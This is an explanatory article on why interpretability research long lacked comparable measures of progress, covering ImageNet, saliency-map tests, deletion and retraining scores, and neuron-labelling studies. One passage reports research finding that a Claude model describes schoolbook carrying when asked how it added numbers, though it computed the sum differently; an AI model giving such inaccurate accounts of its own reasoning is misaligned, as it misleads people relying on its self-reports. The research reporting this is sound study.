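# Why interpretability research long lacked comparable quantitative measures of progress

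## What a comparable measure of progress requires

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its programmers write a training procedure rather than the rules it follows, and this procedure adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers (the weights) until the outputs come close to the desired ones. A network that labels photographs takes in pixel values and produces a score for each category, such as "strawberry" or "tiger". A language model takes in text and produces a score for every word that could come next. Engineers can read every weight in a network they built and still not know why "tiger" scored highest.

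Until about 2024, most interpretability research consisted of saliency maps, studies of single neurons, or case studies of circuits. All three produced many papers, but there was no numerical measure for judging whether the explanations of 2022 were better than those of 2016. Image recognition, a neighbouring field that worked on some of the same networks, did have such a measure.

### The ImageNet contest

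ImageNet is a collection of some 14 million hand-labelled photographs. From 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest using part of it. In the classification task, they gave every research group the same training set of about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. They also released 100,000 test photographs but withheld the labels. Each group ran its program on the test photographs and sent its guesses to a server for scoring.

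The marking rule appears in the organisers' own account, by Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. A program could name five categories for each photograph, and an answer counted as right if any of the five matched the label:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j}\, d(c_{ij}, C_i)$$

Here N is the number of test photographs, C_i is the label of photograph i, and c_i1 to c_i5 are the five guesses. The function d equals 0 when a guess matches the label and 1 otherwise, so the minimum is 0 if any guess is right. The organisers allowed five guesses because each photograph had only one label, and a picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple.

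| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues and the last two from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook. Someone outside the field can follow its history in the right-hand column. In 2012 AlexNet, a deep neural network with 60 million weights, beat a runner-up that had an error rate of 26.2%, and by 2014 all the top contestants had switched to deep neural networks. Even small gaps could be meaningful. GoogLeNet led the second-placed entry in 2014 by less than one percentage point, but when the organisers resampled the test photographs to see how far chance could move the scores, the two 99.9% confidence intervals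 did not overlap. The human error rate was about 5%, though that figure comes from one trained annotator who labelled 1,500 photographs; a second annotator, with less practice, got 12% wrong. The organisers retired the classification task after 2017 because it had little left to measure.

The table has a flaw, because only the entries from 2012 onwards were evaluated on exactly the same test. The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and brought in 90 dog breeds in 2012. The longer comparison therefore needs a defence, and Russakovsky and colleagues give a reasonable one, that the scale of the task stayed constant.

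### Three requirements

The scores in the right-hand column were comparable partly because every group tested its program on the same photographs with the same labels. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes what happens in particle physics when papers use different datasets. One paper reports algorithm A on one dataset, another reports algorithm B on a second, and nobody can tell whether A is the better algorithm or merely had easier data.

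The contest also had a fixed scoring rule. In the early years the organisers computed three error rates: the five-guess rate, a stricter rate that counted only the program's top guess, and a hierarchical rate that penalised confusing two dog breeds less than mistaking a dog for a container ship. All three ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers kept only the five-guess rate. This agreement was lucky, because sensible rules can rank entries differently. When they do, the choice of rule decides the winner, and a field that never settles on one rule has no common ranking.

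The remaining requirement is a reason to believe that the score tracks what people care about. People don't care about 100,000 particular photographs from the web for their own sake. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat this as a measurement problem, much like the one psychologists face with intelligence tests. They write the logic as M(F) ∧ A → I, where the measured scores M of a set of models F support a broader inference I only together with additional assumptions A, which need evidence of their own.

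For ImageNet, that evidence is mixed. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set by the original recipe, and existing programs did about 11 to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking held. Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 ImageNet models on other image collections and found almost the same order there. The scoring rule also produces some odd results. A program that answers "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer gets full marks, while one that names two other schnauzer breeds and an Irish terrier gets none. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that an ImageNet score is a poor estimate of how often a program will err on photographs in general but a good guide to which program is better. Knowing which program is better is enough to track progress.

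A comparable measure has to rank results from different papers and years in a way that people have grounds to trust, but it doesn't have to capture everything that matters about a method.

DARPA, the American defence research agency, adopted what is now called the Common Task Framework in the late 1980s, after researchers had failed to keep a long run of grand promises about machine translation and vision. The framework combines public training data, competitors working on a common task, and a referee who scores them on hidden data. As Freiesleben and Zezulka point out, DARPA had the money and the authority to make it the norm. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark partly by its adoption, as a dataset and a metric that a community of researchers takes up to compare methods. Under this definition, even a good test is not a benchmark if only the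 group that invented it runs it.

### What interpretability researchers study

Interpretability has different objects to score. Each layer of a network holds a list of numbers computed from the layer before, each called a neuron, or unit. A neuron's value changes with the input, so researchers look for the inputs that raise it most and try to name what they have in common. Sometimes those inputs have no obvious common property. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), a review of the field, describes a single neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. Cases like that led researchers to speak of features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, whether in one neuron or in a pattern spread across many.

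A saliency map is a picture or highlighting that marks the parts of an input said to matter most for the output. One common method takes a photograph that the network has labelled "dog", calculates how much a slight change to each pixel would change the "dog" score, and gives the pixels with a large effect a bright colour. If the dog is in a street, a map that highlights its muzzle would suggest something very different about the network than a map that highlights a street sign.

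A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one specific behaviour. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a small example in a Claude model that was asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. In the proposed circuit, features for "Dallas is in Texas" become active first and feed into a separate representation of "the capital of Texas is Austin", and the model then produces "Austin".

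Researchers test such a proposal by changing the model's internal values and observing the effect on its output. An ablation, for example, replaces a value with zero, an average, or the value it takes on another input. Anthropic's researchers did something similar with a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model had represented the word "rabbit" before it began the second line. When they subtracted the "rabbit" part of its internal state, the second line ended in "habit". In the Dallas case, they swapped the Texas features for California ones, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

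An effect like this can also come in degrees. For language models, researchers often express it as a logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong next word. Suppose the intact model scores "Austin" five points above "Sacramento", and an ablation shrinks the gap to one point. The ablated part could then be said to account for four of the five points, or 80% of the behaviour. Replacing the same values with averages instead of zeros might well have given a different percentage.

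### Plausible and faithful explanations

Answers on ImageNet could be scored because a person had already looked at each photograph and written down what was in it. Such an independently known correct answer is called a ground truth. ImageNet's ground truth was imperfect, since perhaps a fifth of the photographs could reasonably carry more than one label, but it did not depend on the programs being tested. Researchers usually have no ground truth for explanations of what goes on inside a network.

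In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities of an explanation that are easy to confuse. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They observed that many papers did not distinguish the two, and that most did not say which one they were evaluating.

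Addition illustrates the difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one. Anthropic's researchers found that their model computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the answer, the other works out the last digit exactly, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That explanation is plausible to anyone who learned to add on paper but, if the researchers are right, unfaithful. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written. Their finding depends on Anthropic's own tools, which the company says capture only a fraction of the model's computation and may introduce artifacts. There is also no known correct account of the computation to check those tools against.

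Asking people to grade explanations does not solve this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a network's decisions. It highlights random meaningful words when the network is right and random punctuation marks when the network is wrong. Users soon find the meaningful words more convincing, so they rely on the network when it is right and do better at their task. An experimenter could score users on a shared set of texts with a fixed rule, and the score would go up even though the highlights don't reflect how the network made its decisions. There would be no reason to treat that score as a measure of faithfulness.

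Researchers have therefore relied on indirect tests. In a popular one, erasure, they delete the words that a saliency map ranks highest and check whether the network's decision changes, as it should if the map is right. These tests rest on assumptions that differ from test to test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with conclusions that can vary by task and model.

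### The question, and four proposed answers

Interpretability research did have quantitative measures. *Pitfalls of Explainable ML* (Verma, Lahiri and colleagues, 2021) lists several that companies were already using: fidelity (how closely a simpler stand-in model reproduces the original's outputs), robustness (whether an explanation holds steady under small changes to the input), and the precision of extracted rules. But someone comparing LIME, a popular explanation method, with xLIME, a slight variant of it, could not measure which was more useful. The paper contrasts this with ImageNet, a shared benchmark for image recognition, and also mentions some early attempts at a standard test for explanations.

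Before about 2024, few of the numbers in interpretability papers met all three requirements at once. Many papers scored a network or behaviour that no other group had scored, and many used their own formula. Even when two papers scored the same thing with the same formula, there was often little reason to think that a higher score meant a truer explanation.

Researchers have offered four causes. The first is a lack of known correct answers to test methods against. *InterpBench* (2024) points out that earlier evaluations of circuit-finding methods relied mostly on circuits that researchers had found by hand, which might not be the real ones. The second is that each paper used its own metric. Jacovi and Goldberg found the working definitions of faithfulness "often unique to each paper and inconsistent with each other". The third is the norms of a young field. Bereska and Gavves call the field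 "pre-paradigmatic", Thomas Kuhn's term for a field that has not yet agreed on its basic concepts, methods and standards of success. The fourth is incentives, which Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) treat as a main cause in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They argue that publication rewards a novel method, and nothing obliges its inventors to beat the previous one on an established test.

These causes overlap, and some may be symptoms of others. For instance, researchers tend to invent their own metrics when a field has no known correct answers to test against, but also when it rewards novelty. If the lack of known answers was the only problem, shared tests that supply them should have made scores comparable fairly quickly, whereas if habits and rewards were a large part of the cause, researchers would have kept choosing their own metrics. Shared tests have existed since 2024, including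 *MIB* (2025), but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still reports that different families of methods optimise for different objectives, which often makes their claimed improvements hard to compare.

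## Saliency maps: judged by eye, then by scores that disagreed

### Making a map from derivatives

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman set out the recipe that many later saliency maps build on. They began with an easier case, a model whose score for a category is a weighted sum of the pixel values. In that model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far more complicated, but for tiny changes to one particular photograph it behaves almost like a weighted sum:

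$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here I_0 is the photograph, S_c is the network's score for category c, and b is a constant. The list w holds one derivative for each pixel value, the rate at which the score changes with that value.

To make a map, a researcher runs the photograph through the network and picks a category, usually the one with the highest score. In training, a procedure called backpropagation works out how each weight affects the output. Here it works out how each pixel value affects the chosen score, while the weights stay fixed. A colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue) and so three derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three, ignoring signs:

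$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

The pixel in row i and column j gets the value M_ij, the largest absolute derivative across the three colours k. For example, a pixel with derivatives of 0.1, −0.4 and 0.2 gets 0.4. The map shows these values as brightness.

Raw maps of this kind look noisy, and a derivative can miss something important. If a network is already certain that it sees a dog, a slight change to the muzzle may hardly move the score, even though removing the muzzle would. Researchers proposed many repairs. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value. Integrated Gradients adds up the derivatives along a path from a blank image to the photograph. Guided Backpropagation throws away negative values on the way back through the network, and Grad-CAM takes its derivatives at a late layer, which gives a coarse, blob-like map. SmoothGrad, by Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues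 (2017), adds random noise to the photograph n times and averages the resulting maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\big)$$

The term N(0, σ²) is random noise, and σ sets its strength.

Smilkov and colleagues wrote that they had no ground truth to score a map against, so they followed earlier papers and judged the maps by eye. They checked whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background, and whether, in a photograph of a monkey and a spoon, the map for "monkey" highlighted the monkey more than the spoon. After inspecting a random sample of 200 images, they judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those from the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. They also chose the noise level by eye. How a map looked also depended on how it was displayed, because a few pixels have such large derivatives that the rest of the map can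 come out almost black unless the researcher caps those values.

These tests measure plausibility. If a network had learned to recognise cows by the grass they stand on, an accurate map would highlight the grass and score poorly.

In a 2023 overview, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz slightly overstates the case by writing that nobody evaluated the early methods quantitatively. Simonyan and colleagues entered their maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where programs had to draw a box around the object. They used each map to start a colour-based segmentation, drew a box around the result, and got a top-5 error of 46.4%, against the winner's 29.9%. This score could be compared with those of other entries, but it measured how well the maps helped to find objects.

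### Randomizing the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found a way to test a map without knowing what the correct map looks like. If a map explains a trained network, it should change when the network changes.

The weight-randomization test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down. On Inception v3, an ImageNet network, this took 17 stages. After each stage, the researchers made a new map of the same photograph and compared it with the original map. For the label-randomization test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a second network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

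The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's. Both failed methods' maps of a bird hardly changed as the network lost everything it had learned. In the label test, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero when the network had been trained on shuffled labels.

Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The outline of the bird was still visible after several stages of randomization, and when the researchers ranked pixels by absolute attribution, the rankings before and after randomization stayed similar. When they kept the plus and minus signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomized the top layers. Whether Integrated Gradients passed therefore depended on how the researchers compared the maps.

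Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no neural network. Its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. This is fairly easy to explain for gradient × input, because even random numbers multiplied by a photograph produce something that looks like the photograph, particularly when most of it is black.

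Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected to the test in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. When an image contains only a handwritten digit on a black background, a random network's map may well highlight the digit, and so should the correct map for a trained network. The two maps can then agree even when the method is not faulty. ImageNet photographs have a milder form of the problem, since many show one object near the centre. In causal terms, the task affects both the trained network and the images used for the test, and so confounds the comparison.

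They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should attend to something that a random one would not. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one, so it passed the test, as did the plain gradient. The reply covers only these two methods and the weight test, and it again relies on example pictures as evidence. Someone using Guided Backpropagation on ordinary photographs would still struggle to tell a trained network from a random one, which was the practical worry in 2018. But the reply does show that a method's failure can be due to the task as much as to the method itself.

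Passing the randomization tests doesn't prove much either. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, compute a map for every category and keep a pixel only if its value is stronger in the chosen category's map than in all the others. In a random network with k categories, each category is equally likely to have the strongest value at a given pixel, so the method blanks that pixel with probability 1 − 1/k. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, about 99.9% of the map goes blank, so the method passes the weight test almost by construction. Gupta and Arora give separate reasons to think that the map survives in a trained network, but the randomization tests can't establish that. The tests also can't rank two methods that both pass.

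### Pointing, deleting and inserting

The pointing game does give a ranking. Its inputs are a saliency map and a box that a person has drawn around the object. If the brightest point of the map lies inside the box, it counts as a hit:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

The score is averaged over the categories in a dataset. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used it in *RISE* to test a method that covers random parts of a photograph thousands of times and records which visible parts keep the network's score high. On the VOC photographs, RISE scored 87.3% with the network VGG16, against 80.0% for the best earlier method. With the deeper ResNet50, RISE scored 88.9%, but an older method scored 90.6%. Petsiuk and colleagues could copy the other methods' scores from an earlier paper because they used the same photographs and networks.

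Yet Petsiuk and colleagues thought the pointing game measured the wrong thing. Suppose a network labels a picture "car" because of the road in it. A saliency map that correctly marks the road counts as a miss because the road is outside the box around the car. The game uses shared data and a fixed rule, but its score tracks faithfulness only if the network relies on the same parts of the image as people do.

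They proposed two scores that leave people out. For deletion, a program removes pixels from the photograph in order of saliency, a few at a time, and records the network's probability for its original answer after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, which is roughly an average over the n steps:

$$\text{deletion} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(x^{(i)}\big)$$

Here x^(i) is the photograph after i removals and f is the probability. A low score is good, since removing the pixels that matter should make the probability drop sharply. Insertion instead starts from a degraded image and restores the most salient pixels first, so a high score is good.

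A program that deletes a pixel from a photograph has to replace it with something. Petsiuk and colleagues considered black, grey and blur, and noted that each can create false evidence. For example, if the program restores an oval patch onto a plain canvas, the network may classify it as a balloon. They chose a blurred starting image for insertion, partly because it gave higher scores for every method. For deletion they chose a constant value, because a good network can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Both choices are sensible, but another group could reasonably choose differently, and *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) starts insertion from a black image.

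Suppose a network gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of showing a dog. Two saliency methods, A and B, each select the 20% of pixels they rank highest, and a researcher covers each selection in two ways.

| Probability of "dog" after covering the top pixels | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Blacked out | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Blurred | 0.6 | 0.5 |

With black pixels, A causes the bigger fall and looks like the better explanation, but with blur, B does, even though the network and the maps are the same in both rows. Perhaps A picked scattered pixels, so that blacking them out covered the dog in conspicuous specks while blurring them left it easy to recognise. A paper that used black would therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that used blur.

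Published scores have a milder version of the same problem. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reran deletion and insertion for several methods, averaging over 100 images per dataset. Petsiuk and colleagues also report ResNet50 results for two of these methods, RISE and LIME.

| ImageNet score | LIME | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues (lower is better) | 0.122 | 0.108 |
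| Deletion, *Benchmarking and Survey* (lower is better) | 0.051 | 0.044 |
| Insertion, Petsiuk and colleagues (higher is better) | 0.694 | 0.727 |
| Insertion, *Benchmarking and Survey* (higher is better) | 0.34 | 0.50 |

If these numbers were a record of progress, both methods would have become far better at deletion and far worse at insertion. But RISE beats LIME on every line, so this one ranking held.

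Other rankings didn't hold from one score to the other. In the 2021 survey, two methods that pass the output score back through the layers, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT, got 0.014 on ImageNet deletion and easily beat RISE, but got only 0.28 on insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* suggests that sharp maps do well on deletion because the probability drops quickly, while spread-out maps do well on insertion because they also restore useful secondary detail. The paper prefers deletion, arguing that its altered images stay closer to the original photograph. The paper's own method also dominates on deletion, while RISE does best on insertion. The argument may still be right, but a field can't settle on one score if each group has a reasonable argument for the score that favors its own method.

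### The same scores for text

In 2020 Jay DeYoung and colleagues released ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of language models. It brought together several datasets in which people had marked the words that justify each answer, and it scored faithfulness with two quantities:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both score an explanation that highlights words in a text, using the drop in the model's probability for its answer. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the highlighted words are removed, and a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted words are kept, and a small drop is good. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.30 without the highlighted words and 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is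 then 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05, both of which look excellent.

When an explanation scores every word instead of selecting a set of words, ERASER removes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averages the results, so researchers don't each choose their own cutoff. But removing a review's adjectives, or keeping only "superb" and "moving", breaks its grammar, which may cause part of the drop in probability. The scores also depend on the model, because one that changes its answer whenever any word is removed will get a high comprehensiveness score whatever the explanation highlights.

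### Retraining the network

Deletion, insertion and ERASER share the weakness of feeding a network inputs unlike those in its training data. If the probability falls after pixels are removed from a photograph, those pixels may have mattered, or the network may just perform poorly on photographs full of grey specks.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network can lose because damaged images are unfamiliar to it. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was still there, and the original network had failed because it had never seen such pictures.

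Their score, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds on that result. For each saliency method they ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch:

$$\text{ROAR}_e(t) = \text{accuracy of a network trained and tested on } D_{e,t}$$

D_{e,t} is the dataset after removing the top fraction t of pixels as ranked by method e. The lower the accuracy of a model trained on D_{e,t}, the better the method has found the pixels that carry the information. Each training run was repeated five times, and a random ranking and an edge detector served as controls.

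They first tested retraining on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information, using the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. When they removed inputs in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the bad ranking look good. When they retrained after each removal, accuracy held until 75% of the inputs were gone and only the useful ones remained.

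On three large photograph datasets, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than the random ranking. SmoothGrad was no better. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps.

The plain gradient passes the randomization tests of Adebayo and colleagues, so it depends on what the network has learned, yet it scores below chance on ROAR. Both results can be correct, since a map may be sensitive to the network and still be poor at finding the pixels that matter. But a researcher choosing a method would draw opposite conclusions from the two tests.

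ROAR has its own problems. It scores a map of one network by training another, and the new network may rely on pixels that the old one ignored. If two parts of a photograph carry the same information, removing one may not lower accuracy, so Hooker and colleagues tested several levels of removal. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a method removes the outline of a bird from every bird photograph, the new network could recognize birds by the shape of the gap.

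The amount of computing required also made results hard to compare. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods at five levels with three trainings each. Those 120 training runs would have taken too much computing on ImageNet, so it used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. *Full-Gradient Representation* used CIFAR-100 with a nine-layer network. These papers all report ROAR, but their accuracies can't be compared directly because the photographs and networks differ. Some findings did carry over. Integrated Gradients did badly again on CIFAR-10, both in the pruning paper and in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021).

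*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* also found that its own method scored slightly below Grad-CAM, which makes smooth maps. The gap closed when the researchers smoothed their map, although smoothing added no information about the network. The version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) for a 2026 machine learning workshop reports a similar, persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD, a later score designed to avoid retraining. It also lists many papers that used ROAR to benchmark their methods, the latest from 2025.

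### Testing the scores themselves

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested whether the scores were consistent, as psychologists do with questionnaires. They had no known correct maps, so they could not confirm that a score was valid, but they could rule it out if it was inconsistent.

They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and made maps of all 10,000 test images with four saliency methods and an edge detector. The main score they tested is a close relative of deletion, the area over the perturbation curve:

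$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \right\rangle$$

Here L is the number of pixels the program alters, one after another, f(x^(k)) is the network's probability for its answer after k alterations, and the angle brackets mean an average over all images. A high score is good if the program starts with the most relevant pixels, but a low score is good if it starts with the least relevant, because those pixels should not matter.

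When the researchers replaced the most relevant pixels first, gradient × input ranked highest with the dataset's average colour as the filler, and a method called SHAP ranked highest with random colours. The ranking depended on the filler, much as in the invented example. When they started with the least relevant pixels, the ranking reversed. Gradient × input came last, and the edge detector, which uses no information from the network, was among the best.

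They then asked whether a score ranks the methods the same way from one image to the next, using Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the observed disagreement between images, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means the ranking is the same for every image, and 0 means the rankings are no more consistent than chance. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value found was 0.48, and many were below 0.2. The method that scores best on average may therefore score worse than others on the image a user cares about.

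The scores also disagreed with each other. Another measure, faithfulness, is the correlation between the relevance a map gives each pixel and the effect of changing that pixel alone. Its correlation with AOPC ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the saliency method, although both are supposed to measure the same thing. Tomsett and colleagues warn that a study of one small network shows only that such scores can be unreliable. Still, that undermines the practice of reporting one score with one filler and calling the top-scoring method more faithful.

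Explanation methods for text disagree too. Many researchers had treated a language model's attention weights, which set how much the model draws on each word, as a measure of each word's importance. According to Chaszczewicz, Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that these weights did not correlate consistently with gradient-based importance or with the effect of deleting a word. In 2021, Neely and colleagues found little correlation among a range of methods, but they objected to using agreement as a test of quality. If two methods disagree, at least one is wrong, but nobody knows which, and agreement is evidence of quality only if one of the methods is already known to be good.

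Software has removed some of the needless variation. Quantus, a library that Anna Hedström and colleagues released in 2022, gathers around thirty scores for evaluating explanations, so two groups can run the same code. But users still choose the score and settings such as the values that replace removed pixels, so two papers that use Quantus can report numbers that aren't comparable.

OpenXAI, released the same year by Chirag Agarwal and colleagues, standardized more of the choices by supplying datasets, trained models, scores and public leaderboards. Some of its scores compare an explanation with the known weights of a simple model. Others, like deletion, alter the inputs and measure how the prediction changes. Its real-world datasets are mostly tables, such as credit records, so a method's high rank on its leaderboards is weak evidence that the method produces good saliency maps for photographs.

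## Neuron studies: counts that depend on what counts as interpretable

A saliency map explains how a network handled one photograph or one text. Researchers who study single neurons want a description that holds for every input, such as "this neuron responds to dogs". If they could describe neurons reliably, an obvious measure of progress would be the share of a network's neurons that people understand. To compute that share, they need to agree on what they are counting and on a rule for when a description is good enough.

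### Two ways to describe a neuron

The simpler way to describe a neuron is to run a large collection of photographs or sentences through the network, sort them by the neuron's value, and look at the top nine or ten. If they all involve dogs, the researcher has a candidate description.

The other way, feature visualization, is to generate an input. A program starts from random pixels and changes them, step by step, in whatever direction raises the neuron's value:

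$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a_k(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here x is the image, a_k(x) is the value of neuron k, and η sets the size of each step. The program uses the same kind of derivatives as a saliency map, but to alter the image. Offert (2017) explains in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* that this procedure often ends in fine-grained patterns that mean nothing to a person, so researchers add a term that favours images resembling natural photographs. The result therefore depends partly on their idea of a natural photograph. It also depends on settings that researchers had tuned mostly for one network, GoogLeNet, according to *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023). Another network's pictures might look worse simply because nobody had tuned the settings for it.

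A generated image can also mislead. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, retell an example by Ferenc Huszár about a neuron that responds to images of random noise, which look like television static. Suppose each pixel in the static is drawn at random from a bell curve centred on mid-grey, and the neuron's value is higher for images that are more probable under that rule. Mid-grey is the most probable value for every pixel, so the image that maximizes the neuron is a plain grey square. But real static is far from plain grey. Its distance from the grey square is typically about σ√d, where d is the number of pixels and σ is the spread of the bell curve. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, that is 224σ. Someone who saw only the generated image would conclude that the neuron detects grey squares.

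Real examples avoid this mistake because static would rank at the top of any collection that contained it, but what the examples show depends on the collection.

### One neuron, three meanings

The final layer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, produces 768 numbers for each sentence, which researchers can treat as 768 neurons. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that activated neuron 221 most. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described dated events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these collections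 would have found a clear and consistent meaning for the neuron.

To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected 624,712 sentences from four sources and had two people judge each set of ten sentences. A set contained the ten that most activated a randomly chosen neuron, the ten that most activated a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mixture of all 768 neurons), or ten random sentences. The judges knew which source the sentences came from but not whether they were top-activating or random.

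| Ten sentences shown | Both judges found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 48% | 38% |

By this test, 80% of the neurons are interpretable, but random mixtures do just as well. Across the four collections, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. They attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of the space of possible values, and sentences close together in that space tend to be about similar things. The sentences farthest in any direction within a region therefore often have something in common, whether or not the network uses that direction. The count also depended on the judge, with one finding 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

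BERT's neurons do carry some consistent information, but the top ten sentences are a poor guide to it. The researchers sorted sentences into five bands by a neuron's value and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from band to band. By chance, that happens 1.7% of the time in one collection and far more rarely in four at once. They found it in all four for 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs they tested.

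### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the human judge with a fixed rule. This was the main early attempt to quantify how interpretable neurons are, and they explicitly presented their score as comparable across networks.

"Network Dissection" first merged several existing image collections into one, called Broden. It labels about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels are attached to individual pixels, and a single pixel can have several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

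They worked with convolutional networks, where a unit produces a coarse grid of values, one for each region of the photograph. For each unit k, they ran all of Broden through the network and found the level T_k that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of locations. They then enlarged the grid to the size of the photograph and marked every pixel where the value reached T_k. This gave a mask M_k(x) for each photograph x, which they compared with the mask L_c(x) of the pixels that people had labelled with concept c:

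$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

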